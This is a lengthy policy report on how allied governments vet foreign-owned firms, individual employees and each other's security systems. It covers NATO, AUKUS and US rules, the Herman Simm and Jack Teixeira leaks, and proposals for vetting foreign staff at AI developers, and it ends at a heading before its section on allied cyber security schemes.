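Foreign ownership worries governments because an owner can appoint directors, replace managers and ask for information that an outsider would have to steal. American rules treat a company as under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in ways that could expose secrets or harm its work on a classified contract, even if that power has never been used. A large foreign loan or dependence on foreign customers can also count. Foreign investment in AI developers raises similar questions.

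Companies disclose these ties on a government questionnaire, Standard Form 328. Officials then consider how sensitive the secrets are, whether the foreign country has a record of spying on American industry, and whether its government owns part of the company. They also consider any security agreement between that country and the United States, so these agreements affect investors as well as factories.

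If the risk is manageable, the company and the government agree on a remedy. The table lists the five main remedies, from least to most restrictive for the owner.

| Remedy | When officials use it | The foreign owner's position | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The investor has no right to a seat on the board | Keeps its shares and votes, but the board formally excludes it from classified information | Not limited by the remedy |
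| Security control agreement | The investor may appoint a director but does not control the company | Keeps its seat, alongside at least one government-approved outside director | Not limited by the remedy |
| Special security agreement | The foreign owner controls the company | Keeps a voice in the business, but approved outside directors outnumber its own | Extra approval needed for the most sensitive categories, with some exemptions |
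| Proxy agreement | The foreign owner controls the company | Keeps legal title to its shares, but approved American citizens vote them | Not limited by the remedy |
| Voting trust | The foreign owner controls the company | Transfers legal title to approved American trustees but keeps the financial benefit | Not limited by the remedy |

Under a proxy agreement or a voting trust, the owner can block a few major decisions, such as a sale or merger of the company, but has no part in daily business. Many owners therefore prefer a special security agreement, which lets them help run the company. A committee of cleared directors and managers oversees security, and the company needs approved plans for its electronic communications with the owner and any services they share.

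An owner that chose a special security agreement kept that influence, but its company used to get slower access to the most sensitive secrets. Before the company could see "proscribed information", which includes TOP SECRET material, intelligence sources, codes and nuclear weapons data, the contracting agency had to make a national interest determination, a finding that giving this company access would serve American security. If another agency controlled the information, it had to agree too.

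Section 842 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019 removed this requirement for some allied-owned companies from October 2020. The exemption covers American subsidiaries that operate under special security agreements and whose parent companies, up to the ultimate owner, are all located in the "national technology and industrial base". The law defines this as the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and, since a later amendment, New Zealand. The American subsidiary of BAE Systems, a British company, has a special security agreement and so benefits. The American subsidiary of a Norwegian company would still need the determination, even though Norway, unlike New Zealand, is in NATO. An exempt subsidiary still needs its clearance, outside directors and security plans.

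MITRE found that reviewing a company and putting remedies in place commonly took 40 weeks or more. DCSA's new plan calls for remedies to be in place within an average of 45 days after the agency learns that a company has been selected or decides there is a risk. Companies must report significant changes in foreign ties within 30 days. Industry representatives at the March 2026 meeting asked for more time. They also said that a question about agreements with foreign persons was so broad that companies took months to answer it, and that the answers were largely irrelevant commercial deals.

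In Section 847 of the 2020 defence act, Congress also extended ownership checks to many Pentagon contracts worth more than $5 million, including unclassified contracts with companies that hold no secrets. The Pentagon was still preparing to apply the rule in late 2025, and MITRE found that people disagreed about how to calculate the $5 million threshold.

### What the form leaves out

An ally sees almost none of this. On the reply half of NATO's form, the replying government gives the level of the site's clearance, or reports that the site has none or that the clearance process has begun. It also states whether the site can protect classified material and has an approved computer system, and up to what level. It then adds the expiry date, if there is one, and any remarks.

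The form has no entry for the date of the last inspection, the site's security rating, past breaches or uncorrected faults. It also has no entry for who owns the company or what remedies apply to a foreign owner. If Norwegian officials ask about an American plant cleared to SECRET, they can receive the same answer whether DCSA inspected it last month or more than three years ago, and whether the company only just passed its review or is the best in the country.

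The answer is short for good reasons. A list of a weapons plant's weaknesses would be valuable to spies, so officials could not send it in an unclassified message, and they would struggle to produce it within five days. A foreign official who has never seen the plant might not know how to interpret 12 minor faults in its training records, but could compare its clearance level directly with the marking on a drawing.

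The government that owns the secret is at a disadvantage because it cannot tell from the form whether the risk is low enough to share an especially valuable drawing, or whether the other authority's standards have slipped. It can ask for more information through other channels, particularly if a bilateral agreement provides for reviews and visits. Any warning on the form itself would have to go under "Remarks", where the authority that granted the clearance decides what to write.

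## Can a state rely on another state's vetting of employees?

Governments vouch to each other for individual employees as well as for sites. Suppose the Norwegian firm that machines missile parts wants to send an engineer to a meeting at its American customer's plant that involves NATO SECRET drawings. Norway has investigated the engineer and granted a personnel security clearance. The United States has never investigated the engineer and relies on Norway's written confirmation of the clearance.

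For a trip, the engineer's firm normally submits a request for visit, a standard form that the Norwegian authority sends to its American counterpart with confirmation of the clearance. For a job or a long posting, the Norwegian authority can issue a certificate instead. NATO accepts either document as proof of clearance. Both contain only the result of the investigation, and the file on the engineer's debts, habits and foreign friends stays in Norway.

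### Citizens of one ally who work in another

The arrangement is simplest when people live and work in the country of their citizenship. NATO's 2015 directive on industrial security has separate rules for those who don't. The table applies them to employees of the Norwegian firm who need access to NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above.

| Employee | Who decides | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Danish citizen | Denmark, which gives Norway a clearance or an assurance | No special conditions |
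| Danish citizen who has lived in Norway for at least five consecutive years | Norway, if its law permits | No access to COSMIC TOP SECRET; nothing adverse in Norway's records; Norway asks Denmark for an assurance that it knows of nothing adverse |
| Citizen of a country outside NATO | Norway | Access up to NATO SECRET |
| Norwegian who is also a citizen of another country | Norway | Where appropriate, Norway should obtain assurances from the other country, subject to its own policy |

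The state of citizenship comes first because it usually has the longest record of a person's life. After five years the host state has a useful record too, but it still has to ask the home state whether it knows of a problem. The rule on dual nationals is looser because an inquiry to a hostile second country would tell its intelligence service that one of its citizens is about to get access to NATO secrets.

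Once the Danish engineer starts work, Norway is better placed than Denmark to notice trouble, such as gambling debts or an unexplained friendship with a foreign diplomat. If Norwegian officials learn something damaging, they must immediately tell the Danish authority so that the governments can decide whether the engineer should keep the clearance. If Denmark suspends or revokes it, Denmark must immediately tell Norway. The firm's facility security officer must then cut off the engineer's access and debrief them. Any other government that has received confirmation of the clearance must also be told of the change.

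These duties depend on someone noticing a problem, but each government sees only part of the engineer's life, and the directive does not require them to compare files while nothing seems wrong. After a clearance expires, the holder may also keep access for up to 12 months while the authority finishes a renewal it has already started.

### Two investigations behind the same word

The reliability of a foreign clearance depends on the investigation behind it, and allies investigate in broadly similar ways. Britain's Developed Vetting, the check for people who need regular access to TOP SECRET material, includes a long questionnaire, searches of criminal and Security Service records, a review of the applicant's finances and a detailed interview. Investigators also talk to people who know the applicant. The American investigation for a Top Secret clearance, called Tier 5, also includes a questionnaire,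 record checks and interviews.

Vetting differs between countries. Some American intelligence agencies, for example, add a polygraph test, which is not a normal part of British vetting. Officials in each country also use their own judgement about how much debt, drug use or contact with foreigners is too much.

American investigators could hardly vet a British applicant who has always lived in Britain better than British investigators can. The British investigators can question the neighbours and read the police file, and they know what is unusual for someone of that age and profession. This is the best argument for mutual recognition of personnel clearances, but it is weaker for applicants who have spent much of their lives in another country.

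### Where recognition stops

Even a high clearance doesn't give its holder access to everything classified at that level. Governments keep their most sensitive material, such as information about intelligence sources, in compartments, and the agency in charge of each compartment decides who may see it. A Briton with Developed Vetting therefore has no right to see the material in an American compartment, and neither do most Americans with Top Secret clearances.

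Other material is closed to foreigners no matter how well their governments have vetted them. Australia marks some secrets AUSTEO, for Australian Eyes Only. According to *Sponsoring a Non-Australian Citizen’s Security Clearance* (2025), a guide from the Australian government's vetting agency (AGSVA), only the agency that created such a document can relax the marking or agree to release a version without the sensitive parts. The American equivalent is NOFORN, short for "no foreign nationals".

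Recognition is also much weaker for people who emigrate than for people who visit or stay at home. An English engineer at Samlesbury can work on American Secret drawings with a British clearance. If Lockheed Martin hired that engineer to work in Texas, the British clearance would no longer be enough, and the engineer could not get an American one without being a citizen. The company would have to apply for a limited access authorisation, which DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes as access to one programme or project, no higher than Secret, that ends with the work.

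To apply, the company needs either a government decision that the information may be disclosed to the engineer or an export licence. It also needs the endorsement of a senior official responsible for the contract and an approved technology control plan, which sets out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. DCSA then requires a Tier 5 investigation, although the engineer will never see anything above Secret. The company can include a foreign clearance certificate "if available", but the certificate does not replace the investigation.

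A different rule applies to NATO's own classified information. If the engineer works for a cleared American company on a NATO contract, DCSA accepts the home government's clearance once that government has confirmed it, but only for the contract named in a letter from the NATO body that awarded the contract. So the engineer could read a NATO SECRET document with a British clearance and still need months of American vetting to read an American classified document about the same missile.

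Australia makes a similar distinction between visitors and immigrants. It can recognise the clearances of people who come on defence business for up to 12 months, provided their country has a security agreement with Australia and their own authority confirms the clearance. An Australian employer hiring a foreigner for secret work must first obtain a waiver of the citizenship requirement, with a risk assessment and an exceptional business case. AGSVA can then vet the person or transfer a clearance from one of Australia's Five Eyes intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). The waiver covers one job, and the employer must review it every year.

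This makes some sense because an engineer at Samlesbury remains under the jurisdiction of the government that granted the clearance, whereas one who moves to Texas comes under the American government, which initially knows little about them. Most foreign researchers at American AI developers have likewise moved to the United States.

### Progress among the AUKUS states

Australia, Britain and the United States ought to find it easier than most countries to accept each other's vetting. All three belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and since 2021 they have also been partners in AUKUS, a programme to build nuclear-powered submarines and develop other advanced military technology. AUKUS needs specialists who can move between shipyards and laboratories in the three countries.

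The AUKUS governments have made more progress on exports than on clearances. In June, the official David Nockels told the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026) that about 620 Australian organisations had registered to use exemptions from export permits within AUKUS. They had exported over $460 million of goods, technology and services to the other two countries without licences. Nockels reported only one development on clearances, a February 2026 agreement between British and Australian ministers to speed up work on several barriers, including clearances.

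In October 2025 Harry Holt of Babcock, which maintains British submarines, told members of the UK Parliament that the three AUKUS countries' separate clearance systems were "probably an irritant" but would become more of a challenge. The engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald said that British experts who go to support an AUKUS partner can lose their clearance and have to reapply, so they can't do their old jobs when they return. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *8th Report* (2026) took up this problem in April.

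The Committee asked the British government to produce a plan within six months for "mutual recognition or continuity" of clearances for AUKUS work. Continuity would be the smaller reform, since Britain could keep its own experts' clearances valid without American or Australian agreement. Mutual recognition would in effect require each government to let another's investigators decide who may read its secrets.

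When a member of Parliament asked what progress ministers had made on recognition, the defence secretary, Dan Jarvis, cited no progress in his written answer of 8 June, *AUKUS* (2026), but promised the House of Commons Defence Committee a full response. That response came out on 9 July as the Committee's *1st Special Report* (2026). The British trade body ADS also listed clearances among the practical barriers that slow collaboration in its account of AUKUS industry meetings at Farnborough.

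Nearly five years after the partnership began, three close allies were still discussing how to accept each other's personnel clearances for a programme they had designed together. The obstacles are likely to be citizenship rules, separate vetting systems and each government's wish to keep the final say. None of the three appears to doubt the others' competence.

### Who works at an AI developer?

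The system would be much harder to apply to an AI developer's workforce. Most of its employees need no clearance, because model weights are not classified, and many come from abroad. Just Security's 2026 article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The article also cites MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which found that 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier.

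Neither figure measures the share of a developer's staff who could not get a clearance. The first includes naturalized American citizens and Americans who studied abroad. The second covers conference authors, many of whom work at universities. The companies do not publish their own figures, though they have recruited heavily from the same pool of researchers.

The methods allies already use could cover some of these people. If an American developer wanted to give a Canadian or French researcher access to its model weights, the US government could ask the researcher's government for an assurance, much as it does for engineers on NATO contracts. That government might need persuading, since the existing agreements concern classified information, but it would have the records and an established channel for replying.

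The United States has no comparable security agreement with China, so it cannot ask the Chinese government to vouch for a Chinese citizen. Only Chinese officials have full access to the police, military and employment records of a person who grew up there, but American officials could not trust a report from them. A clean report might come from the intelligence service that had recruited the researcher, and officials might give a bad report to punish a critic or deprive an American company of a valuable employee.

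American investigators would therefore have to do all the vetting themselves, as Norway would for an employee from outside NATO. How much they could learn depends largely on how long the person has been in the country. If a researcher came for a doctorate ten years ago, investigators could check a decade of American tax returns and talk to landlords, supervisors and colleagues, but they would have almost nothing to go on for someone who arrived last year. In both cases, they could learn little about relatives in China, whom the authorities there could pressure even if the researcher is loyal to the employer.

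If a state such as Japan asked Washington for an assurance about the staff of an American AI developer, it could not tell from a plain "yes" whether the answer covered a researcher from Ohio or one whose first 25 years nobody in Washington could check.

### Export law and the technology control plan

Other American industries have long employed foreigners near sensitive technology without giving them clearances. Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, although they can't hold clearances. Semiconductor makers, aerospace firms and universities manage such releases with technology control plans like the one DCSA requires for limited access authorisations.

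The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security recommends that AI developers adopt such plans, but adapt them to log what employees ask their models and what the models produce. Logging which files an employee opened, as an aircraft company can, would not be enough, because an employee with access to a powerful internal model can have it produce controlled information that was never in a file.

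A plan doesn't remove the need for licences. Exceptions let companies release some controlled technology to citizens of partner countries without a licence, but no such exception covers Chinese citizens. The employer must apply separately for each person and include a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that technology will leak. The employer must keep the person away from the controlled work until officials decide. Military technical data falls under the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), under which the policy is to deny licences for Chinese citizens.

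That creates a problem because a developer can't always know in advance whether a model's answer will count as military technical data. *Just Security* suggests keeping the employees concerned out of work designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model, such as some tests of its knowledge of chemical or biological weapons, and letting them use models for other work. The US government has gone much further at least once. In June 2026, a licensing order led Anthropic to cut off its own foreign employees from two models.

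### Looking at contacts instead of passports

Section 126.18 of ITAR lets companies abroad that lawfully receive American defence articles judge employees of other nationalities as individuals. If a British firm employs an Indian engineer, for example, the engineer's nationality alone does not bar access. The firm can rely on a clearance from the British government, or it can screen the engineer for "substantive contacts" with certain countries of concern. These include regular travel to such a country, continuing contact with its agents or citizens, business or financial ties there, and other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion.

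An American AI developer could borrow this test, though not the legal exemption attached to it. The test would work well for an Indian- or Iranian-born researcher who left long ago and has few remaining ties. It would be less helpful for a recent Chinese graduate who calls her parents every week and flies home for the New Year, because ordinary family life would count as continuing contact and regular travel. The company would probably need the government's help to judge which contacts matter.

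*Just Security* proposes to match the depth of the check to the damage an employee could do:

- Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on government lists.
- Staff who use unreleased models, or test models for dangerous biological, chemical or cyber abilities, would go through a review of their substantive contacts.
- The few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the most rigorous scrutiny, based on the guidelines the US government uses for clearances. These weigh foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability, among other things. The checks would continue for as long as the person had access.

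The government similarly grades its own posts by the harm their holders could cause. The method also gives developers a reason to redesign their systems so that fewer people can copy the weights. Reducing that number from 200 to 20 would leave a developer with 180 fewer people to investigate in depth.

### A California obstacle

Most frontier AI developers have their headquarters in California. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a job applicant must disclose the nature and scope of the investigation, get the applicant's written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report.

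This is reasonable for most jobs but a serious problem when screening for spies, because a foreign agent could read the report, learn what aroused suspicion and pass it on. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation concerned with economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all.

*Just Security* describes two possible solutions. Federal officials could do the sensitive part of the check, keep the findings and give the company only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 already offers AI developers help with vetting. Alternatively, Congress could override the state's procedural rules for a defined set of sensitive jobs. Under either solution, a rejected researcher would have little chance to correct a mistake, such as being confused with someone of the same name. Federal checks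 would also help foreign governments, which could rely on an American official's judgement instead of that of a company's private investigator.

### Would strict vetting drive researchers away?

The main objection to all this is that it could drive away the people the United States most needs. China recruits researchers through programmes such as Qiming, and President Xi Jinping has set a goal of "competitive advantages in talent competition" by 2035. A scientist who expects months of questions about relatives and permanent limits on access to interesting work may prefer a job in Beijing, London or Toronto. This could also harm security, because the scientist would legally take years of experience to a competitor.

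*Just Security* uses this objection as an argument for graded vetting, under which most employees would notice little and only a small group would face an intrusive investigation. It also notes that other high-technology industries have lived with the deemed-export rule for decades. But it doesn't estimate how many researchers would leave under a strict or a graded system, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The comparison with other industries is also imperfect, because an aerospace firm can often find a citizen for a sensitive post, while an AI developer may want a particular person, one of a few dozen in the world who can do the work.

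The hardest question under the graded system is still whether a Chinese citizen with a clean American record should ever join the small group with access to the weights. A developer and its own government may accept some risk to hire an exceptional researcher. A foreign government that depends on the developer's security would probably be stricter, since it would share the damage from a theft but gain much less from the hire.

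## Who checks that a government protects its allies' secrets?

When Norway confirms that an engineer or a factory holds a clearance, the United States relies on the Norwegian system that granted it. The NATO Office of Security, a small staff at the alliance's headquarters, sends inspectors to member states to check whether their systems follow NATO's rules. The United States also sends its own teams to countries that receive its military secrets. But such visits did not expose Herman Simm, who ran Estonia's national security authority while spying for Russia.

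### An office that inspects and reports

Enclosure B of NATO's main security policy, C-M(2002)49-REV1, sets out the Office's duties. The Office periodically inspects how member states protect NATO's classified information. It surveys countries outside the alliance before and after they receive NATO material. If a document is lost or may have been compromised, the Office coordinates the investigation with the governments concerned. It reports on the state of security to the Security Committee and to the Secretary General, who heads NATO's civilian staff.

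The Office also helps write the rules. NATO's *Primary Directive on CIS Security* (2024), which covers communication and information systems, lists one of the Office's staff as the responsible official. The Security Committee approved the directive under a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless a member objects before a deadline. The inspectors therefore apply standards that every government they inspect could have blocked.

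Like the Security Bureau of the 1950s, the Office mainly inspects, advises and reports. It cannot dismiss a careless official or stop a member from receiving secrets, so a government with a bad report answers to the other governments.

Those governments do most of the inspecting themselves. Under the policy, each national security authority inspects the civil and military bodies in its own country that hold NATO classified information. It must inspect those that hold COSMIC TOP SECRET material, or atomic information marked ATOMAL, at least every 24 months, unless the Office has inspected them in that time.

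In Slovakia, for example, the National Security Authority inspects state bodies, municipalities and companies, according to its *Annual Report 2022*. Its 230 officers and employees that year also vetted people and companies, certified equipment and oversaw the country's cyber security. The *Report on Activities in 2023*, which the same body published under the English name National Security Office, counts 3,716 NATO items that passed through its central registry. Of these, 1,121 were SECRET and none was COSMIC TOP SECRET. The separate ATOMAL registry recorded no classified documents. A member can therefore handle more than a thousand SECRET items in a year without receiving any of the material for which the policy sets a 24-month limit.

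### What the inspectors looked at in Skopje

NATO does not publish its inspection reports, and the public accounts come mainly from the governments it inspects. North Macedonia, which joined the alliance in 2020, published short notices about two visits while it was still a candidate.

In March 2010 two inspectors, Robert Keil and Josef Holubik, came to Skopje with a NATO team that was assessing the country's preparations for membership. The Directorate for Security of Classified Information, the national security authority they inspected, reported in *NATO Inspection* (2010) that they covered all areas of its work and gave a "very favourable assessment" of its progress.

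The Office returned in May 2012, and this time its representative also visited the registries at ministries and other state bodies, according to the Directorate for Security of Classified Information's *Inspection visit by the NATO Office of Security (NOS)* (2012). The representative's first impression was positive, and the Directorate received additional documents on information security. The inspection measured progress since the previous one, and NATO included the results in its report on the country's Membership Action Plan, the programme that prepares candidates to join.

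A registry is an office that records each classified document it receives, passes it to people entitled to see it, and tracks where it goes. These records make it a good place to test a security system. Inspectors can pick an entry in the log and ask to see the document, or take a document from a safe and look for its entry. They can then check whether everyone who signed for the document was cleared at the time, whether the room meets the standard for its contents, and whether officials have approved the computer network that carries electronic copies.

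National authorities also check their registries abroad. In December 2009 the Directorate inspected its registries at the country's missions to NATO and the European Commission in Brussels, and at NATO's military headquarters in Mons, as it reported in *Inspection of the registers in Brussels and Mons* (2009).

The notices from Skopje state the overall result but list no faults, and a government has little reason to announce a poor result on its own website. NATO does not publish its findings on individual members, the share of inspections that go badly, or what happens to a member that fails. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the inspections are demanding or nearly everyone passes.

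The Office probably has more influence over candidates than over members, because a bad inspection could count against a candidate in the membership report. Once a country has joined, the other members can press it to correct faults, or they can be more cautious about what they send it, but they can't realistically threaten to expel it.

The Office's inspections also cover only part of what a country holds. The Slovak National Security Authority complains that NATO and EU rules apply only to information those organisations originate, while national secrecy laws differ between members, which causes problems when several states work together. If the United States sends Slovakia a secret drawing under a bilateral agreement, outside any NATO project, the Office has no mandate to check how Slovak officials handle it. A good report from the Office would still suggest that the Slovak system is sound.

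### Who inspects the factory?

The Office has little direct oversight of companies, because national authorities are responsible for inspecting contractors. An inspector from Brussels may see a factory during a visit to a member state, but only to check a sample of the national authority's work.

In the United States, DCSA inspects contractors that hold NATO documents. According to DCSA's *NATO Sub-Registry*, a company becomes a "NATO control point" if it has a direct contract with a NATO agency and must keep NATO SECRET or higher material on its premises. The company appoints an officer to log the documents, make spot checks, report losses and carry out a full inventory every year. When it destroys NATO SECRET documents, it must keep the destruction certificates for five years.

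DCSA's rules call for an on-site review of each control point every 24 months. A 2020 version of the agency's page listed physical security, storage and accountability among the subjects reviewed. The 24-month schedule is more frequent than DCSA's recent reviews of the average cleared site, but the agency's page does not show how often DCSA meets it.

The company then sends its inventory to DCSA, which combines it with other companies' inventories in an annual "Muster Report" for the Central U.S. Registry. NATO's inspectors can compare these records with their own and ask how DCSA carries out its reviews. But they normally have to rely on the American government to tell them the condition of a safe in a particular factory, as any ally would.

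### American visits to allied governments

The United States checks for itself how other governments protect its secrets, rather than leaving this to NATO. Under its National Disclosure Policy, which governs the release of classified military information to foreign governments, officials must judge whether the recipient will give the information substantially the same protection as the United States does. A general security agreement is normally enough to show that a government intends to do so. An interagency committee sends teams to examine the government's security system and find out whether it can.

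The voting members of the National Disclosure Policy Committee include the State Department, the Defense Department and the armed services. The Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), a Pentagon agency, provided the committee's secretariat and led its evaluations of foreign governments' information security, according to DTSA's page *National Disclosure Policy Committee (NDPC)*, archived in 2016.

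Pentagon guidance from the 1990s describes how such a survey works. The team begins with the laws, regulations and organisation behind the host country's system, and asks what has changed since the last visit. It then examines how the government and its contractors do three things:

- investigate people and grant them clearances
- control documents, including the route an American document takes from the national registry to its final user
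- protect buildings and storage

The team learns most of this by talking to the host's security officials, but it also asks the American embassy for its views. Its report describes the country's security programme and goes to every department and agency on the committee. Foreign officials review the American system in a similar way.

The committee can also ask the intelligence agencies to assess how well a foreign government protects information and follows its own rules. This check is valuable because it does not depend on what the hosts choose to show their visitors. An ally might be offended to learn of it, but a government that relies only on arranged meetings could easily be misled.

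If a survey finds that a country cannot provide the required protection, American officials are supposed to refuse the release, unless they obtain an exception because sharing would clearly benefit the United States. They can refuse without persuading other allies that the country has failed. The United States does not publish the survey reports, so outsiders cannot tell how often a survey has stopped a release or an exception has allowed one to go ahead.

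### The spy who ran Estonia's system

Herman Simm, who spied for Russia for 12 years, joined Estonia's Defence Ministry in 1995 and became head of its new national security authority in 2001. Estonia entered NATO in 2004. *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole* (Lobjakas, 2009) reported that from then until 2006 Simm had full access to many of the alliance's secrets and knew its security procedures intimately.

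Simm's duties included security clearances for military, security and intelligence staff, according to eesti.ca, a news site for Estonians in Canada. His Russian handlers also wanted him to identify people they might recruit. His job put him in an unusually good position to do this, because clearance files show who is vulnerable and why.

He had a good reputation at home. In February 2006 he received the Order of the White Star at the presidential palace for service to the nation, according to the History News Network's *New Documents Reveal Truth on NATO's 'Most Damaging' Spy*, which excerpts an article in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*.

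On 25 February 2009, an Estonian court sentenced Simm to 12 and a half years in prison and ordered him to pay €1.288 million in damages, according to EUobserver's *Estonian sentenced for NATO and EU secrets to Russia*. He had sold nearly 3,000 pages for about $131,000, according to *Simm sold 3,000 pages of intelligence to the Russians* in Maclean's. A classified 141-page NATO study of the damage called him the spy "most damaging in Alliance history", according to a *Der Spiegel* extract in the Atlantic Council's *NATO Report Concludes Estonian Spy “Most Damaging in Alliance History”* (2010).

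Simm met his handlers several times a year in other EU countries, and one of them, a Russian intelligence officer, led Western intelligence services to him, according to the Warsaw Institute, a Polish think tank. The Estonian security service then gathered evidence with help from allies and arrested him in September 2008. He had lost his post in 2006 but stayed at the ministry as an adviser and kept copying documents for Russia. Leivat, a commentator on eesti.ca, credits efficient counter-intelligence for his exposure and argues that Estonia's security services had a solid reputation.

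### Could an inspection have caught him?

Estonia prepared for NATO membership under the same kind of action plan as North Macedonia. Simm had run Estonia's national security authority for about three years when the country joined, so any NATO inspectors who came to Tallinn in that period would have been examining his department, and probably questioning him. American survey teams also rely mainly on conversations with the host's senior security officials, so they would have had the same problem.

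Checking the registries would not have helped much. An inspector who compares the log with the shelves can find a missing document, but Simm could copy papers and leave the originals in place. A log entry showing that he had read a NATO report would have looked normal, because reading such reports was part of his job. Theft of model weights presents the same difficulty, because copying the file leaves the developer's copy untouched.

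Inspectors might still have noticed conditions that made his work easier. They could have asked whether one official should control both the country's classified documents and the clearances of the people who read them. They could have checked whether anyone else had to approve copying, or whether senior staff had to report foreign trips. After 2006 they could have asked why he still had so much access as an adviser, although investigators who already suspected him would have had reason not to alarm him. NATO has not disclosed whether any inspector raised these points.

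None of this would have shown where his loyalty lay. That was a matter for vetting, which had its own weakness in countries that had recently been under Soviet rule. According to Leivat, NATO members agreed that past membership of the Communist Party would not automatically disqualify someone from a clearance, but that attendance at one of the party's elite schools would. Russian handlers responded by telling their agents to hide such schooling. The rule can still catch applicants who answer honestly or lie carelessly, but it works less well against agents whose handlers know the questions in advance.

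NATO's public response was limited. In April 2009 it expelled two diplomats from Russia's mission to the alliance, and news reports linked the expulsions to the case. NATO published neither the damage study nor a list of reforms, so it is unclear what the alliance changed in its inspections.

NATO has revised many of its rules since then, apparently for other reasons. According to the Slovak National Security Office, in 2023 the Security Committee was reworking its directive on industrial security and classified contracts, and planned new documents on telework and on foreign ownership, control or influence. Such rules would do little to stop a trusted official from copying documents at the office.

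Estonia stayed in the system despite the scandal. Its allies had reasons to keep it there, since it had caught the spy, prosecuted him and worked with them on the investigation. Cutting it off would also have encouraged other governments to keep quiet about spies they found in their own ministries.

### The largest sharer also leaks

In 2023 the United States had a serious failure of its own. Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had posted classified documents to a chat group on Discord, including assessments of the war in Ukraine and intelligence about allied governments. The FBI arrested him that April, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

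Teixeira held a Top Secret clearance and worked at a guarded base where the rules required staff to report suspicious behaviour. His supervisors had twice told him to stop looking into intelligence he did not need for his job, but he kept his access. An Air Force investigation found that some members of his unit knew about his conduct and deliberately did not give security officials the full details.

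Allied inspectors visiting the United States a few months earlier could have confirmed that it had investigators, secure rooms, access rules and a way to report concerns. Inspectors in Tallinn could likewise have confirmed that Estonia had a functioning authority and orderly registries. Such visits can establish that a state has a working security system, but not that its secrets are safe.

Few allies could have punished the United States for the leak by withholding their own secrets, because most receive far more intelligence from Washington than they give. The American survey teams can recommend that a small ally receive less until it improves, but an ally that finds fault with the American system cannot make a comparable threat.

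## Why do allies not accept each other's cyber security certificates?

The United States accepts a British facility security clearance for SECRET drawings, but not a British cyber security certificate for sensitive unclassified drawings. Suppose a firm in Lancashire machines brackets for an American missile. If the drawings are SECRET, the Pentagon asks the British government for a security assurance and relies on the answer. If they are controlled unclassified information, the firm itself must meet the rules of an American scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), and report the result directly to the Pentagon. The same is true for a Canadian firm.

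### What the American scheme checks

CMMC is mostly a way of checking whether companies follow older rules. Since 2016 the Pentagon has required contractors that hold controlled unclassified information to meet 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171, a document from the US standards agency. Contractors must, for example, ask for a second proof of identity at login, limit what each employee can open, keep logs and fix known software flaws. A shorter list of 15 requirements protects "federal contract information", the ordinary unpublished paperwork of a government contract.

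For years companies simply declared that they complied with the Pentagon's cyber security rules. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that companies did not apply the rules consistently, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The Pentagon set up CMMC the next year, then simplified it after small firms complained about its complexity and cost. The first CMMC requirements entered contracts on 10 November 2025.

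| Level | Information | Requirements | Planned check | Check since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year | Self-assessment every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | Outside assessment every three years if the information is defence-related, otherwise self-assessment | Self-assessment every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | 110, plus 24 stricter ones | Pentagon assessment every three years | None required |

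Companies must also affirm every year that they still comply. At Level 2, a company that misses some requirements can receive a conditional status but must then close the gaps within 180 days, according to the Pentagon.

The outside assessors are private firms that the contractor chooses and pays. The Cyber AB, a nonprofit under contract to the Pentagon, accredits them. The Pentagon planned to bring in the checks over three years, starting with self-assessments and adding outside assessments in Phase II, on 10 November 2026. According to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, Level 3 reviews were to start in November 2027, and CMMC was to cover all relevant contracts from November 2028.

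### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase II and all later stages. Its announcement, the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), blamed compliance costs, which it said were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, also cited a severe shortage of assessors, according to MeriTalk. Companies must still meet the 110 requirements and protect the information, but for now they mostly check their own compliance. The Pentagon kept the right to make "select government-led assessments".

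A task force had 60 days to review the whole programme, and companies could send comments until 14 August, according to Regulatory Oversight (2026). The comments only partly supported the official reasons for the pause. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's summary of press reports, describes internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Some respondents complained about the price of outside assessments, but respondents also frequently mentioned software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and confusion about which information they had to protect. Those burdens come largely from the 110 requirements, which the Pentagon has not suspended.

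Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, these include clearer marking of sensitive information, credit for work done under other security frameworks, a newer version of the standard and a narrower restart of Phase II. The Pentagon had approved none of them by 30 October and does not appear to have announced a decision since. The original start date for outside assessments has passed, and only self-assessments are in force.

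This makes any negotiation with allies harder. A government that wanted the United States to accept its certificates would not know which standard to match, or whether the Americans would still want outside assessors in a year.

### Three allied schemes

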